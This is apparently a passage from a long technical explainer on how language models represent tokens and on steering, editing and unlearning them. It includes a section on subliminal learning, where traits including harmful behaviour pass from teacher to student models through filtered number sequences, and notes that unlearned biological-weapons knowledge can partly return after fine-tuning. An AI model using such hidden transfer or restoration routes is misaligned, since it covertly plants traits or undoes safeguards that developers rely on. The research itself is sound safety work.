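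A model can still give a likely word the right probability. Two dimensions are enough to put any one token first with near certainty, because any number of output vectors can lie on a circle and a long hidden state can point at any of them. In the three-token example, a push of 20 along "owl" gives it a probability of 0.9997. Basri and Jacobs (2026) proved in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of top tokens. The limit mainly affects the many unlikely tokens.

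*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) gave this limit its name and hypothesised that natural language needs more dimensions than models have. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested this on about 84,000 contexts from the training data of the Pythia models. He counted which tokens followed each context, then fitted the best possible hidden states and output vectors with a width of 2,560 and no other constraint. The fit was much closer to the counts than the predictions of any trained Pythia model, even the largest, so the width of the output layer was not what limited the models for these contexts. The result might not hold for many more contexts, and training involves about 300 billion predictions.

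A model with more tokens than dimensions must have some overlap between tokens, but this unavoidable overlap is also small, about 0.016 at a width of 4,000 on the 1/√m estimate from Liu and colleagues. If no overlap were larger than that, a push that multiplied the odds of "owl" by 148 would multiply those of any other token by at most 1.08, measured against a token with no overlap. "Owl" and "087" therefore don't have to share a large overlap. Large overlaps come from training, as with "cat" and "Cat".

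Training has the same limit as raising a word's probability by hand. The error on each prediction implies a change to every logit, but the layers receive only the part of that change that the output vectors can express. Godey and Artzi (2026) found in *Lost in Backpropagation* that the output layer discards 95 to 99% of this training signal's magnitude in five families of models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen3. They also trained models with a width of 576 on an artificial language in which each sequence repeats one symbol. Two dimensions are enough to represent this language, but with 131,072 symbols the models didn't learn it properly at any learning rate tried. So a model may fail to learn a separate adjustment for one word even when its weights could represent one.

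### Tokens that can never come first

For some arrangements of output vectors, no hidden state puts a given token at the top. Suppose the example had a fourth token, "Monday", with the output vector (0.5, 0.4). This vector is half the "owl" vector plus a quarter each of the "087" and "Tuesday" vectors, so the logit of "Monday" is the same weighted average of the other three logits. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so "Monday" can never rank first, although the model can still pick it when it samples at random. The same is true of any token whose output vector lies inside the shape that the other vectors enclose, unless the model also adds a separate constant to each logit.

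Doubling the vector of "Monday" to (1, 0.8) solves its problem but creates another. The vector of "087" is now three-quarters of the "Monday" vector plus a quarter of the "Tuesday" vector, so "087" can at best tie for first place. Editing one output vector preserves the ratios among the other tokens' probabilities at every position, but it can prevent one of those tokens from ever being the model's sole top choice.

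Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, checked how often real models have tokens that can never score highest, whatever the hidden state. For each token, they started with a hidden state equal to the token's own output vector. If another token scored higher, they reflected the state across the boundary where the two tie, and repeated this up to 2,500 times. If the token still didn't score highest, they used an exact method that either finds a hidden state where it does or proves that none exists.

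None of the 7 language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT, had a token that could never come first. Thirteen of the 143 translation models did, all from one collection with a width of 512. The affected tokens were mostly single characters and garbled strings, and only two were word stems. For the language models, the search took fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average, so a state equal to a token's own output vector nearly always puts that token first.

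These models are old and narrow by current standards, and the problem should be rarer in newer, wider ones. Grivas and colleagues expect it to disappear above about 30 dimensions in random matrices with 10,000 tokens. The test covers hidden states that are possible in principle, some of which the layers may never produce.

### Limiting the spill

Since a push on the hidden state can't be perfectly isolated, the practical aim is to find the one that disturbs the other tokens least. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, propose a method for this called dual steering. It works with the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The researcher chooses the direction b in which that average should move, then finds the push that moves it there in small steps, solving

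C Δh = ε b

at each step. Here ε is the size of the step and C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors under the current probabilities, so tokens that are likely at that moment count the most. In the three-token example, the average should move from the midpoint between "087" and "Tuesday" straight towards "owl", and the push that achieves this points along (0, −1), as before.

They prove that, of all the hidden states that give a concept the desired strength, dual steering reaches the one whose probabilities have the smallest KL divergence from the original. They tested it on Gemma-3-4B with a sentence that breaks off after "US taxpayers to build and", steering the model from plain verbs towards third-person forms. Ordinary addition gave a lot of probability to "to" along the way. Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", with much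 less going to other words.

Ordinary addition sometimes did well too, usually when nearly all the probability was already on the words being swapped. The team also warns against judging a push by the odds between a few chosen tokens, as in the earlier test with "King" and "king", because those odds can stay constant while much of the probability moves to other tokens. They tested only the last hidden state, whereas most steering happens in earlier layers.

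### Owls in lists of numbers

The pairing of "owl" and "087" comes from an attempt to explain an odd result in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't in the required number format and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student never saw the instruction about owls, yet its preference for them rose substantially. The same happened with other animals, with trees, and with harmful behaviour, even after they removed numbers with bad associations such as 666.

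The transfer generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models. Sequences from GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, suggested that the crowded output layer is responsible. In their account, instructing the teacher to like owls raises the probability of "owl" and also of certain numbers whose output vectors overlap with it. These entangled tokens appear slightly more often in the teacher's sequences than they otherwise would. When the student learns to write them more often, the same overlap raises the probability of "owl".

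To find such numbers, they told Qwen2.5 7B Instruct to love an animal, asked for its favourite animal, and looked for the number tokens with the highest probability. Then, without any fine-tuning, they told the model that it loved one of these numbers. The number 087 moved "owl" from a probability of 1% into the five most likely answers, and 23 raised "cat" from 1% to 90%. Prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 of 18 for fine-tuning on number sequences. Both methods worked for bear, cat and penguin, and both failed for bull, dog and lion.

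For most animals, the entangled numbers appeared more often in sequences from that animal's teacher than in sequences from the other teachers. In GPT-4.1 nano, restricting the teacher to tokens with a probability above 0.05 reduced the success rate of the transfer for owls from 60% to about 28%. Zur and colleagues conclude that unlikely tokens contribute to the effect but don't fully explain it.

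### Whether entanglement carries the preference

The prompting experiment doesn't directly show whether output tokens are entangled or, as a separate question, whether entanglement explains subliminal learning. Entanglement in the output layer concerns tokens that compete for the same position. In the experiment, "087" was in the prompt and "owl" came later, so any layer could have connected them. A model can also learn such a link from text. For example, plate 121 of an 1827 book on American birds shows a snowy owl, and some chatbots associate 121 with owls.

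*It's Owl in the Numbers* doesn't directly test whether the output vectors of "owl" and "087" overlap more than those of "owl" and other numbers. A quick look inside Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, gives the idea little support. Telling the model to like an animal raised the score of the animal's name, and the logit lens showed this increase growing by an average of 0.18 per layer across ten animals. The increase for the five numbers most entangled with each animal grew by only 0.03 per layer, with a standard deviation of 0.04.

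The scores of different numbers also tended to rise or fall together, by an amount that depended mostly on the animal. If all numbers rise equally, their odds relative to each other don't change, so you can't tell from a list of numbers which animal the teacher favors. The few numbers that rose most would then mostly reflect noise. This was a brief, informal experiment on one small model, so it is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning studies that follow.

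In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) conclude that the transfer depends on a small number of divergence tokens and doesn't need entanglement that holds across all contexts. Divergence tokens occur at the rare places where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. For example, a teacher that prefers owls might continue a sequence with 5 where one that prefers cats would write 7. When the team left these tokens out of the training signal, most of the transfer disappeared. Fine-tuning a single early layer was enough to produce the transfer, which suggests that the student stores the preference far from the output vectors.

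Their account can also explain why excluding unlikely tokens weakened the transfer, since doing so probably removes many of the places where teachers differ. It also fits an earlier finding by Cloud's team that shuffling the numbers among all of a teacher's responses drastically reduced transmission, although each number still occurred as often as before. If the extra copies of "087" carried the preference by themselves, shuffling shouldn't have mattered so much.

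In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (May 2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues tested how much the transfer depends on the fine-tuning method. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with LoRA at different ranks. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the added matrices can change each weight matrix. The table shows how often the student named the teacher's animal.

| Animal | Before fine-tuning | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 |
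|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 10.6% | 1.2% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 17.3% | 21.4% | 2.1% |

The transfer peaked at a different rank for each animal and disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes the weights without a limit on rank. The LoRA runs kept the output vectors frozen, so any entanglement between them was the same at every rank. Entanglement therefore can't be sufficient for subliminal learning, though it could still contribute.

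The cat results also suggest that transfer doesn't require unlikely tokens to appear in the data. Cats transferred best when the teacher always chose its most likely token, so the sequences never contained low-probability numbers. For eagles, more random sampling worked better.

Changing the surrounding text could remove the effect. All the Qwen students in the table were trained and tested with the model's standard opening instruction, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". When Nief and colleagues tested without this instruction, the owl student trained at rank 64 chose owls 1.0% of the time instead of 21.4%. Switching on the LoRA weights only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles, and switching them on everywhere except at "Qwen" removed it. If the student had learned to write certain numbers more often at every position, one word in the instruction should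 not have had this much influence.

"Artifact" may be too strong a word for the whole phenomenon. Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose workings OpenAI doesn't disclose. They also proved that one sufficiently small training step on any of a teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher if both started from the same weights. The proof doesn't involve overlapping output vectors. The team also produced the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Lack of room in the output layer can hardly be the cause there, because the network has only ten digits to tell apart.

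The explanations suggest different precautions for anyone who trains one model on another's output. If a fixed set of entangled numbers carried the preference, the trainer could identify those numbers in advance and remove them from the data. Divergence tokens depend on the teacher and on the place in the sequence, so finding them means running teachers with different preferences on the same text and comparing what each would write. Rewording the prompts may be easier, since Schrodi and colleagues found that small changes in wording usually suppress the transfer.

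## Rewriting or erasing what a model knows about a word

Making a model treat owls as daytime hunters requires changing what it knows about them, whereas making it write "owl" more often does not. That knowledge is stored mostly in the layers, which use the same weights for every word. Researchers call replacing such knowledge model editing and removing it unlearning.

### Reliability, generality and locality

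An edit pairs a prompt with a new answer. A common example is "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", which is false because Darrieux was a French actress. Researchers choose false answers so that the model can't pass the test using what it learned before the edit.

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, use the three standard measures of an edit:

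| Measure | Test prompts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The edited prompt itself | How often the model gives the new answer |
| Generality | Rewordings of the prompt | How often the model gives the new answer |
| Locality | Prompts about other things | How often the edited model gives the same answer as the original |

Reliability and generality compare the model's answer with one the researcher has written down. Locality only checks that the model's answers to unrelated prompts haven't changed, so the locality score depends on which prompts the researcher counts as unrelated.

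A locality test that includes prompts the new fact bears on counts entailed changes as errors, so a model that had learned that olives are metal would lose points for no longer recommending them for salads. Testing only on prompts far from the edit avoids this problem but can miss real damage. Wang and colleagues worked with 452 categories and drew their locality prompts at random from the ones they weren't editing. If an edit to "publisher" ruined only what the model knew about the two most similar categories, a random draw would pick one of those two about once in 225 tries.

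Unlearning seems to do the most damage to things the model represents similarly to the target. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and then made them unlearn the digit 9, either by running the training in reverse on its images or by training on random labels. Accuracy fell most for the digits that the classifiers represented most like nines.

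They measured the fall against a classifier retrained without any nines. This separates damage from legitimate change, because a change that retraining would also cause doesn't count. For a simple linear model that unlearns one example x_f by reverse training, they proved that the extra squared error on another example x_q is approximately proportional to

(x_q · x_f)²

If all the vectors have the same length, the damage to an example whose vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the deleted one is a quarter of the damage to an example with an identical vector. At a cosine of 0.1, it is a hundredth.

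Unlearning can be judged against a model retrained without the text to be forgotten, though retraining a large language model is very expensive. Rewriting has no such standard, because nobody has a body of text in which olives are metal and everything else is unchanged.

### An olive made of metal

An early experiment tried to measure the entailed changes directly. In *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023) gave everyday things new properties in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. In their running example, an olive "is made of metal".

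Their method, REMEDI, changes a hidden state and leaves the weights alone. It runs the model on a description of the property, averages the hidden states into one vector, converts that vector and adds it to the state at "olive":

h′ = h_olive + M h_property + b

Training sets the matrix M and the vector b once, for all words and properties.

Hernandez and colleagues used a survey of the features people attribute to 541 everyday things to find out which properties go together. Metal things, for instance, tend to be shiny and hard. The researchers used 5,000 test cases to compare REMEDI with putting the new fact into the prompt. The table shows the average change in the probability of a feature, in percentage points.

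| Feature | Fact in the prompt | REMEDI |
|---|---|---|
| Goes with the new property ("shiny") | +0.4 | +7.1 |
| Belonged to the thing before ("green") | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Unrelated | 0.0 | +0.2 |

REMEDI changed the related features far more than the unrelated ones, as a good edit should. This is partly because Hernandez and colleagues trained M and b on pairs of features that occur together, rewarding the method when adding one feature made the other more likely. The method generalised to new pairs in the test, but the result doesn't show that GPT-J would have inferred on its own that a metal olive is shiny.

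The old features changed little on average, but the changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. Some features rose and others fell, probably because some of them, such as being edible, conflict with being metal. The model's probabilities for the old features also matched the survey less well afterwards, with the correlation falling from 0.26 to 0.19. The experiment didn't show whether this drop was damage to what the model knew about olives or roughly what we should expect for a metal olive, since the people in the survey were describing ordinary ones.

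Hernandez and colleagues also tested REMEDI on CounterFact, a standard collection of false facts about named people, places and things. REMEDI never changed predictions about similar but different names, because it acts only on the name being edited. ROME, which edits the weights of a feed-forward network, left 79.1% of such predictions unchanged, and ordinary fine-tuning left 10.6% unchanged.

However, a perfect locality score doesn't rule out damage to the edited word. When REMEDI changed the origin of Wiener schnitzel to Japan, GPT-J generated text describing it as a Japanese anime series. When REMEDI made the mathematician Leonhard Euler an opera composer, the model generated text giving his birthplace as Venice. The schnitzel result is plainly damage, but the Euler result is harder to classify. Opera composers aren't necessarily born in Venice, but enough of them are that a reader who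 knew only his profession might guess it.

### Redefining a category

Wang and colleagues tried a change that should have many consequences. They replaced each category's definition with another's, so that "publisher" might mean a very tall building, and then asked the model whether members such as Victoria University Press still belonged to their category.

The definitions changed much more easily than the judgements about members. In Llama 2 7B Chat, fine-tuning scored 100% on reliability but changed fewer than 1% of the judgements. ROME scored 92% and changed about a third. A model can evidently give a new definition of "publisher" and still classify publishers by the old one. A locality test that included the members would have given the fine-tuned model a nearly perfect score for this failure.

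### What happens when the prompt contains "not"

Most current editing methods, including ROME, change the weights at the point where the model processes a name. Their developers first trace which hidden state most affects the answer, which is usually the one at the last token of the name. Let k be the state at "Darrieux" as it enters a chosen weight matrix W. The method searches for an output m that would make the model answer "English", and then changes the matrix by Δ so that

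(W + Δ)k ≈ m

The smallest change that does this exactly is

Δ = (m − Wk) kᵀ / (k · k)

With this change, any other state k′ gets a share of the edit equal to (k · k′)/(k · k). A state perpendicular to k is unaffected, and one that resembles k gets most of the edit. Practical methods also use a sample of ordinary text on which the model's outputs should stay the same. This protects text like the sample, but it doesn't teach the model when the new answer would be wrong.

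Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, exposed this gap by adding the word "not". They tested nine methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, making 2,000 edits from each of four collections of facts, in batches of 100. Some edits used the usual statement ("The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English") and others used its negation ("is not English"). They gave the edited models both kinds of prompt and counted how often the first answer was exactly the word in the edit.

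The table shows the percentage of Llama's answers that matched the edit made with MEMIT, a method that makes many edits at once. The percentage should be high in the first and third rows and close to zero in the other two.

| Edit | Prompt | Multi-CounterFact | ZsRE | MQuAKE | Wiki-CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is English" | "is" | 98.2 | 95.5 | 96.7 | 77.5 |
| "is English" | "is not" | 69.4 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 6.2 |
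| "is not English" | "is not" | 97.8 | 94.8 | 95.6 | 73.7 |
| "is not English" | "is" | 81.5 | 83.5 | 79.0 | 43.6 |

The other eight methods gave similar results in Llama. Qwen's scores varied more, but the edits usually still produced the same word with or without "not" in the sentence.

Liu and colleagues' claim that all nine methods collapsed on all four collections is too strong. On Wiki-CounterFact, edited Llama models gave the target after "is not" only 4 to 8% of the time. Even there, teaching the model that something was false often led it to say it was true, as the last row shows.

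That last row is also the best evidence in the experiment. Liu and colleagues don't report what the unedited models answered after "is not", so the second row has no baseline. Language models often handle negation badly, so an unedited model might also have answered "English" some of the time. The last row doesn't have this problem, because its prompt has no negation and an unedited model would normally have answered "French".

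The model processes "Darrieux" before "is" or "is not", which helps explain the result. The state k is identical in both sentences, so changing the weights at that point produces the same altered state whatever comes next. Only the later layers could combine that state with "not", and the search for m does little to encourage this because it optimizes for one answer to one prompt and includes no case in which the model should withhold that answer.

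The usual way of scoring edits makes the problem harder to see, because it counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more likely than the old one. By that standard, MEMIT scored 99.6% on the plain Multi-CounterFact prompts and 91.4% on the negated ones, so adding "not" made little difference.

Liu and colleagues also turned each edited fact into a statement and asked the model whether it was true. With MEMIT on Multi-CounterFact, Llama produced the new answer for 98.2% of the edits but called only 64.6% of the statements true. Qwen's figures were 93.4% and 37.3%. The percentages called true may be somewhat too low because the team left out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit but kept those that went from true to false.

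They argue that editing finds shortcuts, and they compare it to adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which noise too faint for a person to see changes the label from "panda" to "gibbon". On this view, an edit links "Darrieux" to "English" without changing what the model has learned about her. The link could also explain why Llama accepted some of the statements, since a sentence containing both words would be more familiar. The results fit this explanation well, but each model had gone through many batches of edits, and their accumulation may have caused some of the failures.

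These tests expose a weakness in the generality and locality measures. The correct answer is always the new one for rewordings of the prompt and the old one for prompts about other people. Neither set includes prompts about Darrieux herself to which "English" is the wrong answer.

### Completing emoticons with a surprised face

A much more local edit started from a part of the weights that already responded to the right contexts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a small language model, with 67 million weights and four layers, into simpler pieces. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of components, each made from two vectors:

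W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Given a hidden state x, component c adds U_c multiplied by the number V_c · x, so V_c determines when the component responds and U_c determines what it writes. Training favoured decompositions in which only a few components matter for any one text. It also required the model to keep working when the other components are removed, even in combinations chosen to do the most harm. The finished decomposition used about 10,000 components.

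Six components in the third layer responded to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. They responded weakly or not at all to the same character elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues took one of them and tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, which ends in the letter "o". They kept V and replaced U with a multiple of the output vector of "o", written u_o:

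W′ = W − (U + α u_o / |u_o|) Vᵀ

The number α sets the strength of the edit. V · x is negative where this component responds, so the edit needs the minus sign to raise the logit of "o".

Changing the colon's own vectors wouldn't have worked, because a colon also introduces lists and separates hours from minutes. Changing the output vector of "o" would likewise have affected its other uses.

The team measured unintended change as the KL divergence from the original model, averaged over two sets of tokens. The first set was the 20 tokens on each side of an emoticon's first character, and the second was all tokens, sampled from the whole dataset, for which the component didn't matter. They plotted both averages against the probability that the edited model gave to "o".

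For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters on the same weight matrix. Training rewarded predicting "o" after the emoticon's first character and penalised changes to predictions on the surrounding tokens. With ten training examples, LoRA did better than the manual edit near emoticons but worse across the dataset. With 947, it did better on both. So a fine-tune with enough examples and a penalty on side effects was more local than an edit aimed at a single component. The manual edit needed no labelled examples, but it did need a decomposition of the whole model, which also supplied LoRA's training examples.

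Several things made this case easy to isolate:

- The model's original training had already produced a direction V that picks out the beginnings of emoticons. Since the edit changes the output by −(U + α u_o/|u_o|)(V · x), it does nothing wherever V · x is zero. The methods that Liu and colleagues tested instead take their direction from a single name's hidden state, which is the same before "is" and "is not".
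- The edit came late in the model, with only one more layer to process the result.
- A surprised face entails almost nothing else. The model doesn't need to change its mind about other things for the edit to be complete, as it would for a metal olive.

Bushnaq and colleagues also say they cherry-picked the example because the model seemed to have a few components devoted entirely to emoticons. Most words probably don't have a similar component.

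In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added an association to one spare unit in the feed-forward network of a model with GPT-2's architecture, without using an existing component. This moved the target token from 578th place to first and raised the model's average error on held-out text by a quarter of one percent. A ROME-style update raised the error forty times as much to get a target into the top ten. The average could still hide damage to a few closely related words.

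Oskin's other tests fit the explanation of the emoticon edit. An edit made before the second layer kept only about a tenth of its direction by the time the model computed its logits, while one made in the last third of the layers kept up to eight-tenths. In models he trained so that units could never be fully inactive, an association added to one unit affected every text until he made a second edit to limit it.

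### How unlearning Paris affects Madrid

Erasing a fact usually means training the model to give the answer a lower probability. In the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", the model could make "Paris" less likely by losing the link between France and Paris, but also by forgetting what "capital" means or that "is" calls for an answer. Training pushes the model toward all of these changes at once, because each lowers the probability.

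The update to a single weight matrix shows why. Let a be the vector that enters the matrix just before the answer, and let g be the gradient at its output, which gives the direction in which the output should change. The training step changes the matrix by a multiple of g aᵀ. As with Δ earlier, this change affects any other text to the extent that that text's input vector overlaps with a. The inputs for "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Spain is" overlap a lot.

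Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, report that in Llama-3.2-1B, unlearning the sentence about Paris also unlearns "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. This figure is the cosine similarity between the weight updates that would unlearn each fact. They did not unlearn Paris and then count how often the model still answered "Madrid".

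For a single matrix and a single answer token, that cosine is a product of two others:

cos(update₁, update₂) = cos(a₁, a₂) · cos(g₁, g₂)

If the inputs had a cosine of 0.95 and the gradients 0.88, for example, the updates would have a cosine of 0.84. For a very small training step, the damage to Madrid relative to the effect on Paris equals the cosine multiplied by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths. So "84% as strongly" is accurate if the step is small and the gradients are about equally long. Real unlearning takes many steps, so the percentage could end up far from 84%.

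The same measure gave much lower values for most other sentences:

| Sentence | Similarity to the update for Paris |
|---|---|
| "The capital of Spain is Madrid" | 84% |
| "The capital of France is Paris", in German | 54% |
| The same, in Spanish | 48% |
| The same, in Russian | 16% |
| The same, in Portuguese | 4% |
| "Salt contains sodium" | 10% |
| "The library is quiet" | −1% |

The update barely affects the Portuguese sentence, even though that sentence states the fact it should erase. The Madrid sentence, which states a different fact in almost identical words, gets most of the effect. The effect seems to depend more on the wording than on the fact, though the evidence comes from one small model and a handful of sentences. Similarly, in an earlier rewriting experiment that Sondej and Yang cite, an edit to facts about "cheese" did not carry over to "fromage".

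Erasure is also easier to undo when it damages shared knowledge. In 50 runs that unlearned dangerous knowledge, Sondej and Yang continued after the model's error on other text had begun to rise, then fine-tuned the model on different facts from the same field. The unlearning done before the error had risen by 0.1% mostly survived, while later unlearning was mostly reversed. In their explanation, the later steps broke general concepts, and when the new training repaired these, the facts that depended on them came back too. For example, a model that seems to have forgotten Paris because its general concept of a capital was damaged might recover it from training on Madrid.

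Sondej and Yang tried to remove the shared part before updating the weights. In a small trial, they used the sentence about Rome to find the parts of the update that were likely to harm other capitals. When they left out single weights, the remaining damage was 33% of the intended effect on a rewording of the Paris sentence. Leaving out whole rows and columns of the matrix cut this to 5%. Their full method goes further and subtracts from a and g the directions common to many texts.

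They tested the full method on Llama-3.1-8B with facts useful for making biological weapons, stopping when the error on general text had risen by 0.1%. After they tried to restore the knowledge through fine-tuning, the remaining drop in accuracy was 80 times as large as with the best rival method. Since accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, the rival's remaining drop was at most 1.25 points, even though the team had allowed it 30 times as much damage. The approach assumes that whatever is common across texts is irrelevant to the fact. This is reasonable for a fact about Paris, but may be less so for the meaning of a word such as "capital", which consists largely of what many sentences share.

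### Models trained to keep biology apart

The similarity between the updates for Paris and Madrid suggests that shared structure causes the damage. Testing this would require keeping the unlearning method and the data the same and varying only how much structure a model shares. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) came close to this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, though with a subject instead of a single fact.

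They trained six models with 254 million weights each on English Wikipedia. About 3.7% of the text came from biology articles, which the models would later have to unlearn. In every layer, the team reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. They then used a technique called selective gradient masking, which treats training texts in three ways:

1. Biology articles change only the reserved weights.
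2. For a random 10% of the other articles, the model has to work with the reserved weights switched off.
3. The remaining articles train the whole model as usual.

The six models used this technique for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of their training. Any training before that was ordinary.

To check that the technique had worked, Wybitul and colleagues averaged the final hidden states over blocks of text and measured how far apart biology and the other subjects were. By all three measures, separation increased with the amount of masking. The biggest jump came between 40 and 60%, dividing the models into a less separated group and a more separated one. Related subjects such as medicine and chemistry, which the team had treated like the other non-biology subjects, also moved away from other articles, but a quarter to a third as far as biology did.

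The team then made every model unlearn biology with three methods, none of which used information about how they had trained the models. Weighted gradient ascent trains the model to predict biology text badly, focusing on the words it was most confident about, while continuing normal training on other text. Representation misdirection pushes the hidden states for biology text towards random directions and keeps those for other text close to their original values. Weight divergence regularization trains on other text while moving the weights as far as possible from their starting values.

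They compared the models at the point where the average error (loss) on biology had risen by 0.4. With natural logarithms, that is a fall of about a third in the geometric mean probability of the correct next token. The table shows how much less the loss on everything else rose in the more separated models than in the one trained without masking.

| Method | Damage to unrelated subjects | Damage to related subjects |
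|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times less | About 4 times less |
| Representation misdirection | About 4 times less | No clear difference |
| Weight divergence regularization | 1.3 times less, within the margin of error | Slightly less, within the margin of error |

On unrelated subjects, the direction was the same for all three methods, and the result was clearest for weighted gradient ascent. Representation misdirection did very little damage in any model, so a fourfold difference matters less in practice. With that method, the model with 20% masking also did about as well as the most separated models, although it was in the less separated group.

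Related subjects are the harder test because they are closest to biology and the unlearning methods never trained on them. Unlearning damaged them more than it damaged unrelated subjects. The fourfold advantage under weighted gradient ascent also held for related subjects.

This is the best available evidence that shared structure causes collateral damage. The earlier studies that Wybitul and colleagues discuss varied the data or the unlearning method and kept the model fixed. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may also change other properties of a model, so the result doesn't completely isolate the effect of entanglement. The method also can't repair existing models, because the separation has to happen during the original training.

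The experiment concerned a whole subject, so only part of the result carries over to single words. The direction of the effect probably does. An update computed from one text changes weights that other texts also use, and it changes the predictions on those texts more when their hidden states are more similar to those of the first text. This applies to words such as "olive" and "fig" as much as to subjects such as biology and chemistry.

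The effect is probably not the same size for single words. Wybitul and colleagues separated biology from subjects as remote as history, whereas a word's closest neighbours belong to the same subject and often appear in the same sentences. The Paris and Madrid example suggests that such neighbours can share most of an update. Wybitul and colleagues also averaged their measurements over long blocks of text, so the results don't show whether two words within biology, such as "enzyme" and "protein", moved closer together or further apart.

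The same method could not give each word its own weights. If each subject takes one head in 32, the model has room for only 32 subjects, and English has tens of thousands of words. The training text would also be hard to sort by word. Wikipedia's articles come with topic labels, but no article is only about the word "cell", which appears in texts on biology, prisons and telephones. Every sentence that contains it also trains the model on the words around it.
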